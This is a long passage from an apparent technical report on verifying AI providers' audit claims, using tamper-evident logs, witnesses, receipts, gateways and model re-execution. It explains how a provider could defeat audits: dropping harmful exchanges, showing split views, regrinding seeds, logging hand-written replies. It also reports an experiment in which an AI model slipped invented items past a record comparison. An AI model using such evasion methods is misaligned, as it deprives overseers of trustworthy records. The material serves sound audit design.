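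The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of website certificates. A website certificate is a file in which a certification authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site, and a wrongly issued one lets an impostor pose as that site. According to Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the logs let site owners discover wrongly issued certificates but don't prevent them. Their specification also adds one prefix before hashing a log entry and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes. Without the prefixes, a provider could pass off the joined hashes a and b as a log entry, because the hash of that pair is also in the tree.

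Site owners have a strong reason to look for false certificates in their names, and the log entries are public. An AI provider can publish its log's roots but not its users' conversations, so far fewer people can check the entries, and the auditor has to do most of the checking.

### Edits, deletions, reordering and back-dating

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder for the actions of AI agents and tested which attacks each layer of protection exposes. They attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the share of attacks the verifier detected.

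| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and roots on a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain revealed edits and deletions everywhere except at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The tree covered that entry too, once the recorder had sealed the batch.

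The auditor can also use published roots to detect back-dating. If an entry's position lies beyond the end of the 11:00 log but within the 12:00 log, the provider added it between those times. If that entry is timestamped 09:00, either it was logged late or the timestamp is false. The auditor can date an entry only to the interval between two published roots, which is an hour if the provider publishes them hourly.

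### Cutting off the latest entries

A provider can hide the last hour of entries by presenting the log as it stood at 11:00, with the genuine 11:00 root. All the proofs will check out, because nothing in the shorter log is false. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder can do this to an older system that stores its check values unencrypted beside the log. The intruder deletes the recent entries and restores an old check value. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts the stored values so that the intruder can't reuse them.

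Encryption doesn't help when the provider is the attacker, because the provider has the keys. The auditor needs to get from someone other than the provider a recent root, signed with its time and the number of entries. For the October claim, the auditor should reject any log whose final root is dated before the end of the month. This check is easy to forget, and Valsorda left it out of the first version of his monitoring tool. He later suggested about 15 lines of code to add it.

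A log entry has no protection until a published root covers it. If the provider publishes a single root on 1 November, it has had all of October to rewrite replies that drew complaints. Publishing a root every hour or every minute leaves less time to do this.

### Different logs for different people

A provider can also keep two logs, one for users and one for the auditor. The users' log includes the harmful replies, so any user who checks will find their conversation on record. The auditor's log omits those replies. Both logs have valid signatures and proofs, and each reader sees only one log. Cryptographers call this a split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent it and that users must therefore trust each log's operator.

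The usual remedy is a group of independent witnesses. Each witness stores only the latest root it has seen for each log. When the provider presents a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Users and auditors then reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness can establish that a log only grows, but it takes several to establish that everyone sees the same log. Witnesses don't check whether the entries are true.

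Requiring more signatures from the same set of witnesses raises the number of dishonest witnesses a provider needs for a split view. If there are *n* witnesses and every reader requires signatures from *q* of them, two conflicting logs can both pass only if at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses sign both, which an honest witness never does. With three witnesses and two required signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. The provider gets that witness and one honest witness to sign the first log, and the same dishonest witness and the other honest one to sign the second. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the provider would need three dishonest witnesses.

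Valsorda's directory of encryption keys requires approval from two of three witnesses, one of which his own firm runs. That is fine for a demonstration, but an AI provider under audit shouldn't run any of the witnesses. The auditor and the users must also rely on the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list for Sigsum, a public log of signatures, notes that if two readers trust entirely separate witnesses, the operator can show each of them a different log without anyone noticing.

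Independent witnesses can be hard to find. Transparency.dev reports 15 witness devices in the hands of trusted custodians, but one Google team is responsible for the whole network. A public blockchain is an alternative when the parties can't agree on witnesses. Bindschaedler and colleagues store each root there. If a provider posts two roots for the same period, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

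Keeping up a split view is also risky for the provider. No consistency proof can rejoin the two logs, so the provider has to keep them apart forever. If two readers compare signed roots for the same number of entries and the roots differ, the provider's signatures on both prove the deception.

### Commit first, then draw the sample

The tree protects the sample only if the provider publishes the root before the auditor names the 2,000 entries. Otherwise, the provider can rewrite the dozen that matter and then build a valid tree. Crosby and Wallach add that a provider which knows certain entries will escape the audit can change those without being caught. The provider must therefore commit while every entry could still be selected.

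A sound procedure for October would go like this:

1. Just after the month ends, the provider publishes the final root and the number of entries, and the witnesses sign them.
2. A public source that the declaration named in advance produces a random value, for example by a dice roll in front of observers or a scheduled lottery draw.
3. The auditor feeds the root and the random value into a published formula that gives the positions of the 2,000 entries.
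4. The provider opens those entries, with an inclusion proof for each.

The random value has to be unpredictable when the provider commits. If the formula used only the root, the provider could change a trivial detail in one entry, compute the new root, see which sample resulted and try again. A provider with a true harm rate of 0.8% would pass on fewer than one sample in 2,500, but an ordinary computer could try thousands of variants in seconds, so the provider would soon find a log with a favourable sample. If the random value appears only after the commitment, the provider gets only one try.

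With a public random value, anybody can recompute the sample. If the auditor chose the value privately, the public would have to trust that the auditor didn't leak it or pick a convenient one. The declaration should also name the exact draw, so that nobody can pick the most favourable of several.

The October sample comes only from risky requests, so the auditor needs to know where those are in the log. Crosby and Wallach show how to label each entry and carry a summary of the labels up the tree. If the summary is a count of risky entries, the auditor can verify the total and locate any one of them, such as the 41,207th. The proof guarantees that the count matches the labels, but the provider wrote the labels, so the auditor should also sample entries marked as harmless.

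The provider might also say that it has lost the text of a selected entry, which can't be recovered from a root. The simplest rule is to count every entry the provider can't open as harmful, so that the provider gains nothing by losing text.

### What "durably recorded" costs

A provider may tell a user that a reply is on record before the record can survive a power cut. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the difference between acknowledging a record and securing it, using a program that checks requests against a policy and logs each decision. In its fastest mode, the program hands the record to the operating system and answers before the data reach the disk. In its safer modes, it waits until the operating system confirms the write. Each answer includes a signed note showing which applies. Beshane built the program after an earlier version had reported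 speeds that its released software couldn't reproduce. He argues that cryptography can't remove the choice between answering early and being sure that the evidence exists.

The table combines those results with figures from Transparency.dev's *Tessera Storage Performance* for Tessera, Google's software for public logs. The two programs ran on different machines, so the comparison is rough.

| Where the record is | Typical delay | Records per second | Survives a crash? | Exposes later edits by the provider? |
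|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the operating system's memory | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 | No | No |
| On the provider's disk | 16 milliseconds | about 242 | Yes, if the disk works as specified | No |
| In a tree, with the root in outsiders' hands | about 3 seconds, plus up to a second for witnesses | about 10,000 | The root does, but the text needs its own backup | Yes |

For an auditor, only the last row counts as durable. Writing to disk protects against accidents, but a provider can still edit its own disk. Holding back each reply until the root is published would add several seconds and annoy users, so a provider would probably send the reply once the record is on disk and publish the root shortly afterwards. Until the root is published, the provider could edit the entry undetected, unless the user already holds a signed receipt for it.

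These speeds are ample for most services. The example service with 10 million requests a month receives fewer than four a second on average. Even a small virtual machine that Google offers for free handled more than 1,500 Tessera entries a second. Beshane's program is the slowest of these because it writes each record to disk separately and in strict order, and adding threads only lengthened the queue. A very busy service would need to write records in batches or keep several logs.

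Recording events also takes little time and storage, and publishing the roots can be cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Posting 1,000 roots to a low-cost blockchain, enough for 100,000 events in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 at the fees they assumed. The price depends on the number of roots rather than the number of events, so posting a root every minute throughout October would cost about $100 on that blockchain and about $307,000 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

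Overload is a more serious problem than price. Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests on tamper-evident systems that record a computer's low-level operations, which arrive much faster than chat requests. An older system, QuickLog2, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. A provider should therefore test its log at peak load, when a system may drop entries even if no one has tampered with it.

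### The statement that integrity supports

If the provider publishes roots throughout October, independent witnesses sign them and the draw comes afterwards, the auditor can state: "Each of the 2,000 entries I examined is identical to the one the provider committed to before the draw. The final log contains every entry covered by the roots published earlier in October, unchanged and in the same order." This assumes that the hash function and signatures are secure and that too few witnesses are dishonest for the provider to present a split view.

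The auditor can't state that the log contains every reply the service sent in October and that each entry accurately records what the user received. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals, because a recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

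## Showing that nothing was left out of the log

A provider can leave a harmful exchange out of its log and still pass every check described so far. Roots, proofs and witness signatures cover only the entries that the provider wrote, and an exchange it never logged doesn't break the hash chain, so showing that the log is complete requires separate evidence.

A small omission can hide a breach. Suppose 600 of October's 100,000 risky requests got harmful replies, a rate of 0.6% against the cap of 0.5%. If the provider leaves 101 of the harmful exchanges out of the log, the log shows 499 harmful replies to 99,899 risky requests, which is just under the cap. In general, a provider with true rate *r* above the cap *c* has to drop a share (*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of its risky exchanges, all of them harmful, to appear to meet the cap. Here that is about one in a thousand risky exchanges, or one in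 100,000 of the service's 10 million requests.

This would be enough to mislead an auditor who read the whole log. The provider would have to leave out more exchanges to pass the October sample, because the auditor certifies only if at most four of the 2,000 sampled entries are harmful. For a 90% chance of passing, the provider would have to leave out about 480 of the 600 harmful exchanges, which is roughly one in 200 of all risky exchanges. An auditor who has only the log can't detect that omission either.

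### Two histories with the same records

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues prove that reading the log more carefully doesn't help show that it is complete. They consider every history of a period that could have produced the auditor's records. They call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

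1. Suppose two histories leave identical records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule has the same input in both cases, so it returns the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".
2. Suppose the auditor has only records that the audited party wrote. Take any history in which the claim is true, and add one violation that the audited party doesn't record. The records stay the same, but the claim is now false. By the first step, the verdict is "undecidable", so a sound rule never returns "supported".

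Signatures, hash chains and roots held by outsiders can't show that nothing was left out of the log, because they depend only on its entries, which are the same whether or not an unlogged action took place. Such a log can still contradict a claim about every action if it records an exception.

Zhao and colleagues' proof is about claims that every action meets a policy, but it also applies to a harm cap. With a cap of 0.5%, a provider's log might show 400 harmful replies to 100,000 risky requests. If the log is complete, the rate is 0.4%. If it omits 101 more harmful replies, the rate is just over 0.5%. The log looks the same in both cases, so the provider can't use it alone to show that the system stayed within the cap.

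An incomplete log can't show that a system exceeded a cap on its rate of harmful replies, because the missing entries may be harmless ones that would lower the rate. A cap on the number of harmful replies avoids this problem. If the limit is 500 a month, 501 genuine harmful entries in a month show a breach, whatever is missing. A rate cap could work the same way if the declaration stated that unlogged exchanges never count in the provider's favour.

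### What the proof assumes

Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited provider may omit actions from the log but never invents them. This assumption favors the provider. Without it, even more histories fit the same log, so the log still can't support the claim. The auditor then also has to look for invented entries, because adding harmless actions lowers the harm rate.

They also assume that outside records are accurate and beyond the audited party's control. In their worked example, these records come from a firm's mail gateway and authorization server, which other teams at the firm run. That is reasonable when the audited party is one team with an AI agent, but when the whole provider is under audit, a gateway run by another of its departments is not independent.

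Even a good outside record may not show who took an action. In one version of their example, the gateway shows four emails and the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email stays undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

The second step of the proof fails if someone outside the provider's control counts the exchanges, because an unrecorded violation would then change the count. The auditor can use this count to certify a slightly incomplete log by treating every missing exchange as harmful. If the log contains 400 harmful replies and 50 of the 100,000 risky exchanges are missing, the rate of harmful replies is at most 0.45%.

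However, with 400 harmful replies among 100,000 logged risky requests, 101 missing exchanges could push the harm rate over the cap. An outside recorder usually can't tell risky requests from harmless ones, so those 101 could be anywhere among 10 million exchanges. The two records therefore have to agree to within about one exchange in 100,000.

### An experiment with two sets of records

Dai and colleagues, who found the tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records, compared three ways of checking a record of an AI agent's actions. The recording software can seal the record with a hash chain, a person or an AI model can read the record closely, or the auditor can compare it with one kept by a second writer. A second writer is a party that keeps its own record of the same events and that the first writer doesn't control.

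They ran five programs that drive AI agents on 14 programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. They repeated the runs with models from three companies.

The seal caught none of the 28 deliberate falsehoods described earlier, which were 14 missing replies and 14 invented sentences.

To test readers, the researchers removed, rewrote or invented one item in each of 115 records. The changes were subtle enough that a strong AI model, shown both versions side by side, couldn't reliably pick out the altered one. Each reader then saw a single version without knowing which it was. The last row of the table comes from a later set of runs, for which they had fixed the comparison rules in advance.

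| Method | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 reads the record | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro reads the record | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the record | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three human readers | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with a second writer's record | 97% (64 of 66) | 0 of 84 |

The AI readers understood the records well, correctly naming the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they were especially poor at noticing omissions. One model called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. Another called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest records.

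The second writer logged every message between the agent software and the model, every process the software started and every file it changed. The researchers compared this outside record with the software's own. They counted items missing from the software's record as omissions, and items found only there as inventions or rewrites. The comparison caught 29 of 30 deliberate omissions. It also found that SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from 15 of the 84 unaltered records.

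Such a comparison needs careful rules about which differences are harmless. In an earlier test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records despite the exceptions the researchers had listed in advance, most of them for the same harmless reason. An AI model that knew the rules also got 35 made-up items past the comparison by repeating genuine sentences. The researchers then allowed each item in the outside record to match only one item in the other record, and all 50 of the model's next attempts failed.

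These runs lasted at most seven minutes, and the system was easy to record because the agent software had to send every message through the researchers' recorder. In the final test, the software had no other network connection. The companies supplying the models are also well placed to keep a second record. Dai and colleagues retrieved one company's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the outside record exactly. When the model's provider is itself under audit, its copies are not independent, so a user, a network operator or the auditor has to keep the second record.

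### Records lost by accident

A missing entry doesn't prove dishonesty, because ordinary software loses records too. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that records disappeared without an error message when several processes wrote to one log at the same time. The loss was 9.66% with two processes and 31.32% with eight.

A provider can prevent most such losses by saving the record before it answers. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an AI agent's actions may go ahead and refuses to answer if it can't save its decision. Shaw sent it 155,946 requests while causing 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and a full disk. Every decision that reached a client was in the log. With a faster database setting that confirms a record before it is on disk, the service lost seven decisions in five runs,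 and the hash chain checks still passed. Shaw detected the losses because the clients had kept their own notes of the answers.

On a laptop, Shaw's service handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for a single customer, well above the example chat service's average of four requests a second. If a provider adopts this design, a missing entry will be harder to blame on an accident. The design doesn't stop a dishonest operator, a case Shaw explicitly excludes.

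If two incomplete records lose entries independently, their overlap can be used to estimate how many entries are missing from both. Suppose 9,000 exchanges appear in both the provider's log and a gateway's record, 900 appear only in the log, and 100 appear only in the gateway's record. Among the logged exchanges, the gateway missed one for every ten it recorded. Applying that ratio to the 100 exchanges that only the gateway recorded suggests that another ten are missing from both.

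In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested a version of this method by repeatedly shutting down the systems that collected an AI agent's logs. One log missed 19% of the actions on average and another missed 30%. A third record showed the final state of the data the agent had changed, and 6.8% of actions appeared in none of the three. The method's 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. When the method used only the two logs, which tended to fail at the same moments, its range contained the true number in ten runs.

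The method also failed without warning when losses depended on the kind of action. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose records a fifth more often for actions that the final state didn't show. The range then contained the true number in only 19% of trials, compared with about 95% without the extra loss, yet it was barely wider. A provider that drops harmful exchanges also creates losses that depend on content, so the method can estimate how many records were lost through carelessness but not how many were removed deliberately.

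### Receipts held by users

A receipt is the provider's signed promise, sent to a user with a reply, that the exchange will appear in the log. It contains a fingerprint of the exchange and a deadline for logging the exchange. After the deadline, the user's device asks the provider for an inclusion proof. If the provider can't supply one, the user can give the receipt to the auditor, and the provider's signature shows that it broke its promise.

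The public logs of website certificates already issue receipts of this kind. Google's Chrome browser at first checked only that the receipts' signatures were valid. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) proposed also checking that the certificates were in the logs. In a reply to Lehmkuhl's *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (2024), Thompson said that checking one connection in 10,000 had been enough to detect certificates that a log's operator had promised to include but hadn't.

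Such light checking works for websites because a site sends the same certificate to all its visitors, but a chat reply usually goes to one person. If users' devices checked one exchange in 10,000, they would have only about a 1% chance of catching even one of the 101 missing replies in the example. A device should therefore check every receipt it gets.

In *VCT* (Xing, Li et al., 2026), the user's device and the provider's server jointly sign a summary of all the user's conversations. The user's devices compare these summaries, which exposes a server that shows them different histories. If the user deletes a conversation, the system keeps a fingerprint of its earlier state, so an auditor can tell a deletion from an omission. In a test with 21 kilobytes of text, the signatures and hashes increased storage by 0.9%.

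The weak point is the software that does the checking, because a provider can leave the checks out of its own chat app. Business customers who connect through their own software are better protected because they can run the checks themselves.

When an AI agent acts on other companies' systems, those companies can issue receipts for its actions. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a record of the call, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log, so that the agent's operator can't remove it. Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason to issue such receipts today and that a service could collude with the operator. The method would suit a cap on harmful actions better than a cap on harmful replies, because a chat reply goes only to the user, not to a service that could issue a receipt.

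### Gateways and network recorders

An independent gateway handles every reply on its way to the user and keeps a fingerprint of each, whether or not the users cooperate. The auditor can compare all the fingerprints with the log rather than a sample, since 10 million fingerprints of 32 bytes take up only 320 megabytes. Zhao and colleagues recommend that official guidance call for a second writer to be named for each kind of consequential action in every deployment, and for the two records to be compared routinely.

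The gateway can't read an encrypted reply, so it must either sit inside the provider's network, at a point before encryption, or record the encrypted data and rely on the provider to hand over the keys later. Chat services also send replies a few words at a time, so the declaration has to specify how to assemble the pieces before taking a fingerprint.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Devices on all the cables would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the auditor, who could later demand the data behind any of them. Optical splitters would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so the design needs no processor that both sides trust. It is meant to detect undeclared computing under international agreements, but an auditor could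 also use the hashes to detect that a reply is missing from a log.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

Any recorder of this kind fails if traffic can go around it. In one of Theodoro's simulations, 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, and the range estimated from the gateway's numbering almost never included the true total. Cankaya and colleagues assume that inspectors physically monitor the building to make sure no other connection leaves it. A large provider may serve the public from many buildings, each of which would need the same monitoring.

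### Bills and token counts

Billing records look promising as a check on the log because the provider wants to charge for every exchange and customers keep their invoices. Itemised bills can reveal exchanges that the provider charged for but left out of the log, but totals can't, because 101 exchanges out of 10 million would typically change a total by about 0.001%.

The provider usually counts the tokens itself, too. *Token Inflation* (2026) describes how a dishonest provider can defeat three recent methods for auditing those counts. Passing such an audit therefore doesn't necessarily show that the provider generated the tokens it reported.

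Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, designed a stronger system for customers who reach AI models through a broker, a firm that forwards their requests to providers. The broker and the provider both sign a record of each call as it passes between them, and either can give it directly to the auditor. The auditor requires exactly one billed item for each call and can use the signed record to detect a call left off the bill. The extra processing took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request.

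The guarantee covers only calls for which somebody submits evidence, so it fails if the broker and the provider both withhold it. People with free or flat-rate accounts also have no itemised bill to compare.

### Unannounced requests from the auditor

The auditor can also use the service like an ordinary customer, save the exchanges and check that each is in the log. Suppose a share *q* of such exchanges is missing. Each one the auditor checks is in the log with probability 1 − *q*. If the checks are independent, all *m* of them are in the log with probability (1 − *q*)ᵐ, so the chance of finding at least one missing is

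1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

If one exchange in a thousand is missing, 2,995 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a gap, regardless of the size of the log. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for their network recorder and calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching misreporting of 0.1% of records.

The number of requests an auditor needs to send depends on what the auditor asks. In the opening example, the provider leaves out one risky exchange in a thousand, but only one in 100,000 of all exchanges. An auditor who sent ordinary requests would need about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of catching an omission. About 2,800 risky requests would give the same chance. Only the requests that get harmful replies are informative, and 2,800 risky requests would produce about 17 of those, which is enough because the provider leaves out one harmful exchange in six.

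The auditor should look up these exchanges only after the provider has published the final root. Otherwise, the provider could add missing entries when the auditor asks for them. The auditor should also leave its own exchanges out of the harm rate, because it chose them to provoke harmful replies.

The auditor's accounts and requests have to look like those of real users, so that the provider can't recognise them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a paper on firms that resell access to AI models, warns that a dishonest reseller can treat test traffic differently from ordinary traffic.

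Looking up entries can also reveal, before the next audit, which accounts belong to the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) hides an auditor's test questions with private information retrieval, a technique for fetching items from a database without its operator learning which ones. The auditor could use the same technique to look up log entries.

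Even if the auditor finds nothing missing, the certificate has to allow for gaps that escaped the checks. The auditor can do this by splitting the 5% error probability equally between the log checks and the harm test. About 3,700 successful checks show, with at most a 2.5% chance of error, that no more than one risky exchange in a thousand was omitted. If all the missing exchanges were harmful, the logged rate would have to be at most about 0.4% to keep the true rate within 0.5%. Testing for that stricter limit with the remaining 2.5% means accepting at most two harmful replies in the sample of 2,000, instead of four. A provider with a true harm rate of 0.1% would then pass 68% of the time instead of 95%.

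### When the user wanted the harmful reply

The detection formula assumes that the auditor is as likely to check a missing exchange as any other. With receipts, this assumption fails when the user wanted the harmful reply. Someone who has obtained instructions for making a weapon has good reason not to report that the exchange is missing from the log.

Suppose half of ordinary users submit their receipts, but only 1% of users whose exchanges are missing from the log do. If one exchange in a thousand is missing, only about one in 50,000 submitted receipts will reveal a gap. Three thousand receipts then have about a 6% chance of exposing the provider, and it takes about 150,000 receipts to reach a 95% chance. If no users with missing exchanges submit their receipts, the gaps will go undetected however many receipts other users submit.

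Receipts are much more useful when the user is the victim. Xing and colleagues cite two lawsuits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs submitted complete conversation records as evidence that a chatbot's replies had contributed to the harm. Signed receipts would make it hard for a provider to dispute such records or leave the conversations out of its log.

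For harms that the user sought, the auditor needs either a gateway, which doesn't depend on the user's honesty, or unannounced requests in which the auditor poses as a malicious user. The October claim requires both. The auditor should match every fingerprint from the independent gateway to a log entry and count any reply the provider can't account for as harmful. Unannounced requests can then test the gateway, because an exchange missing from both the gateway's record and the log shows that the service has another route to its users. They would not reveal a route that the provider opens only to customers it already knows. According to Zhao and colleagues, even having all the required records can't rule out that an action bypassed every recorded path.

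## Showing which model version produced each reply

A log can include every exchange and still record some of them incorrectly. Provenance consists of two claims about each entry: the user received the logged reply, and the declared version produced it. If the first claim is false, the log may show a polite refusal where the user received a harmful reply. If the second is false, the provider may have sent more conversations to the lenient version than it declared, or used a cheaper model it never declared.

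An auditor can hash a logged reply and compare it with the gateway fingerprints and user receipts described above to confirm what the user received, but these records don't show which model version wrote the reply. The auditor doesn't need to know this to estimate the overall harm rate by sampling a closed log, but does need to know it to check the routing weights, to apply a cap that sets a ceiling for each version, or to issue a certificate that covers only the declared versions.

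Services sometimes deviate from the models they name, through fraud or by mistake. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights, the numbers that define a model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept a model from picking its most likely next words and put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

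### Re-running a sample of entries

The most direct check is to run the model again. Before October, the provider publishes a hash of each version's weights, hidden instructions and settings. After the log closes, the auditor picks entries at random, loads the version that matches the published hash and repeats the computation.

The result rarely matches exactly. A model picks each token partly at random, so the auditor needs the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. Rounding can also change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) adds long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests it is handling. According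 to *Hawkeye* (2026), the rounding method and the order of addition are among many unspecified details of Nvidia's chips, so the same model can give different outputs on different GPUs even with the same input and seed.

These tiny differences can change a whole reply, because one different token alters everything the model writes after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one input 1,000 times through a large Qwen model with random sampling switched off and got 80 different outputs.

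The auditor can avoid this divergence by feeding the logged request and reply through the model together. At each position, the auditor then checks which token the model would pick next, given the logged text so far, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later checks. This is three to five times faster than generating a new reply. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 2,000 replies of 500 tokens each would cost a few dollars.

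### Telling rounding from a different model

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. One common sampling method adds random noise, derived from the seed, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If *ℓᵢ* is the logit of token *i*, *gᵢ* is its noise and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, then the total is

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T gᵢ*.

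In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the auditor recomputes these totals with the same seed and measures how far the logged token's total falls below the highest. The gap is zero if the logged token has the highest total. If the auditor's top two tokens have totals of 12.31 and 12.30 and the log contains the second, rounding can easily explain the gap of 0.01. A gap of 3 suggests that a different model produced the token. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens, limiting the influence of extreme values, and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold.

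To set the threshold, the researchers measured how much variation rounding causes in honest runs. They ran each model on two types of GPU, with two software packages and different ways of dividing the work. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly identify a copy of the model that stored its weights in only 4 bits each. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

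A broad definition of honest variation can hide small changes. For one Qwen model, the researchers could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's, but not when they allowed for both types of GPU. One software package deviated so much on that model that the researchers excluded it from the main honest set. The declaration should therefore name the acceptable hardware and software in advance. Otherwise, the provider can later blame any mismatch on an unusual machine.

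Other researchers are trying to make the tolerance tighter or unnecessary. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each mathematical operation in the network. *Hawkeye* is designed to reproduce the GPU's rounding behaviour. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) computes with whole numbers, and its checking procedure tests whether a repeated run gives an identical output and hashes the result. With such a system, an auditor could compare hashes, but the provider would also have to run its service in integer arithmetic.

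Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of the model's internal activity, which the provider records while the model generates a reply. The fingerprints exposed the 4-bit copy from just two tokens. However, they show only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write a harmless reply by hand, run it through the strict version and log a perfect fingerprint.

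### Who chooses the seed

Re-running an entry has a similar weakness if the provider chooses the seed. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful reply 5% of the time. After sending a harmful reply, the provider can try another seed, which will give a harmless reply 95% of the time, and log that reply and seed instead. The auditor's re-run will match the log, because the strict version produces that reply from that seed. The seed therefore has to come from something the provider can't change afterwards, and the auditor still needs the gateway's fingerprint.

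In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) hash the seed with each token's position, so one seed fixes all the random choices in a reply. A provider could derive that seed by hashing a public random value with the conversation's identifier and the turn number. The log would then need to hold the exact text the model received, including hidden instructions and earlier turns, along with the identifier, the sampling settings and the model version.

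The checks run on a separate, isolated server, so the weights can stay on the company's premises. They are designed for an attacker who controls the machines that answer users, but not the whole company. If the company itself may be adversarial, the auditor has to control the checking server, which a company with secret weights may refuse to allow.

### IMMACULATE: proofs for a few random requests

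Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, let the provider keep its weights secret and prove how it computed a few randomly chosen replies. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model, which uses more exact numbers than the copy that serves users.
2. For each reply, the provider records the model's logits at every choice it makes, such as picking a token, and sends the user a commitment to them along with the reply.
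3. The auditor sends requests while posing as an ordinary user. After receiving a reply, the auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof.
4. The provider recomputes the reply with the full-precision model, forcing it to make the same choices. It then proves how far the recorded logits are from the recomputed ones, without revealing the weights.

The proof yields a distribution of distances rather than requiring an exact match, and these distances are small for an honest copy. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the researchers counted how often the probabilities for the next choice differed by more than 0.1 in total variation, the largest gap in the probability of any set of outcomes. This happened at 0.017% of choices for an honest 16-bit copy, 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% for an 8-billion-parameter substitute.

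The auditor flags a reply if too many of its distances are large. With thresholds that should flag at most one honest reply in 100,000, the method flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of replies from 8-bit copies, depending on the model and the type of question. It flagged between 42% and 99% of replies from smaller substitutes. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation from a few thousand honest replies, none of which the method flagged.

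Even a 1% detection rate is useful if the auditor checks enough requests. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check detects cheating 1% of the time when it occurs, checking a random request has a 0.001 probability of catching the provider. About 3,000 checks then give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues reject a provider only after four flags among 3,000 daily checks. The cheating provider still has at least a 30% chance of rejection each day and is very unlikely to avoid rejection for a month.

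Recording and committing to the data reduced the number of replies the system could produce by 1% or less. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original reply. The researchers call this negligible for services with billions of requests, but 3,000 proofs for the October service would take as long as generating 1.2 to 2.7 million replies, though the proofs run on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. At their estimate of about a kilobyte per token, ten million replies of 300 tokens would need three terabytes of storage. They suggest deleting unaudited records after a set time, but an auditor who draws a sample from a closed log needs the provider to keep the records until after the draw.

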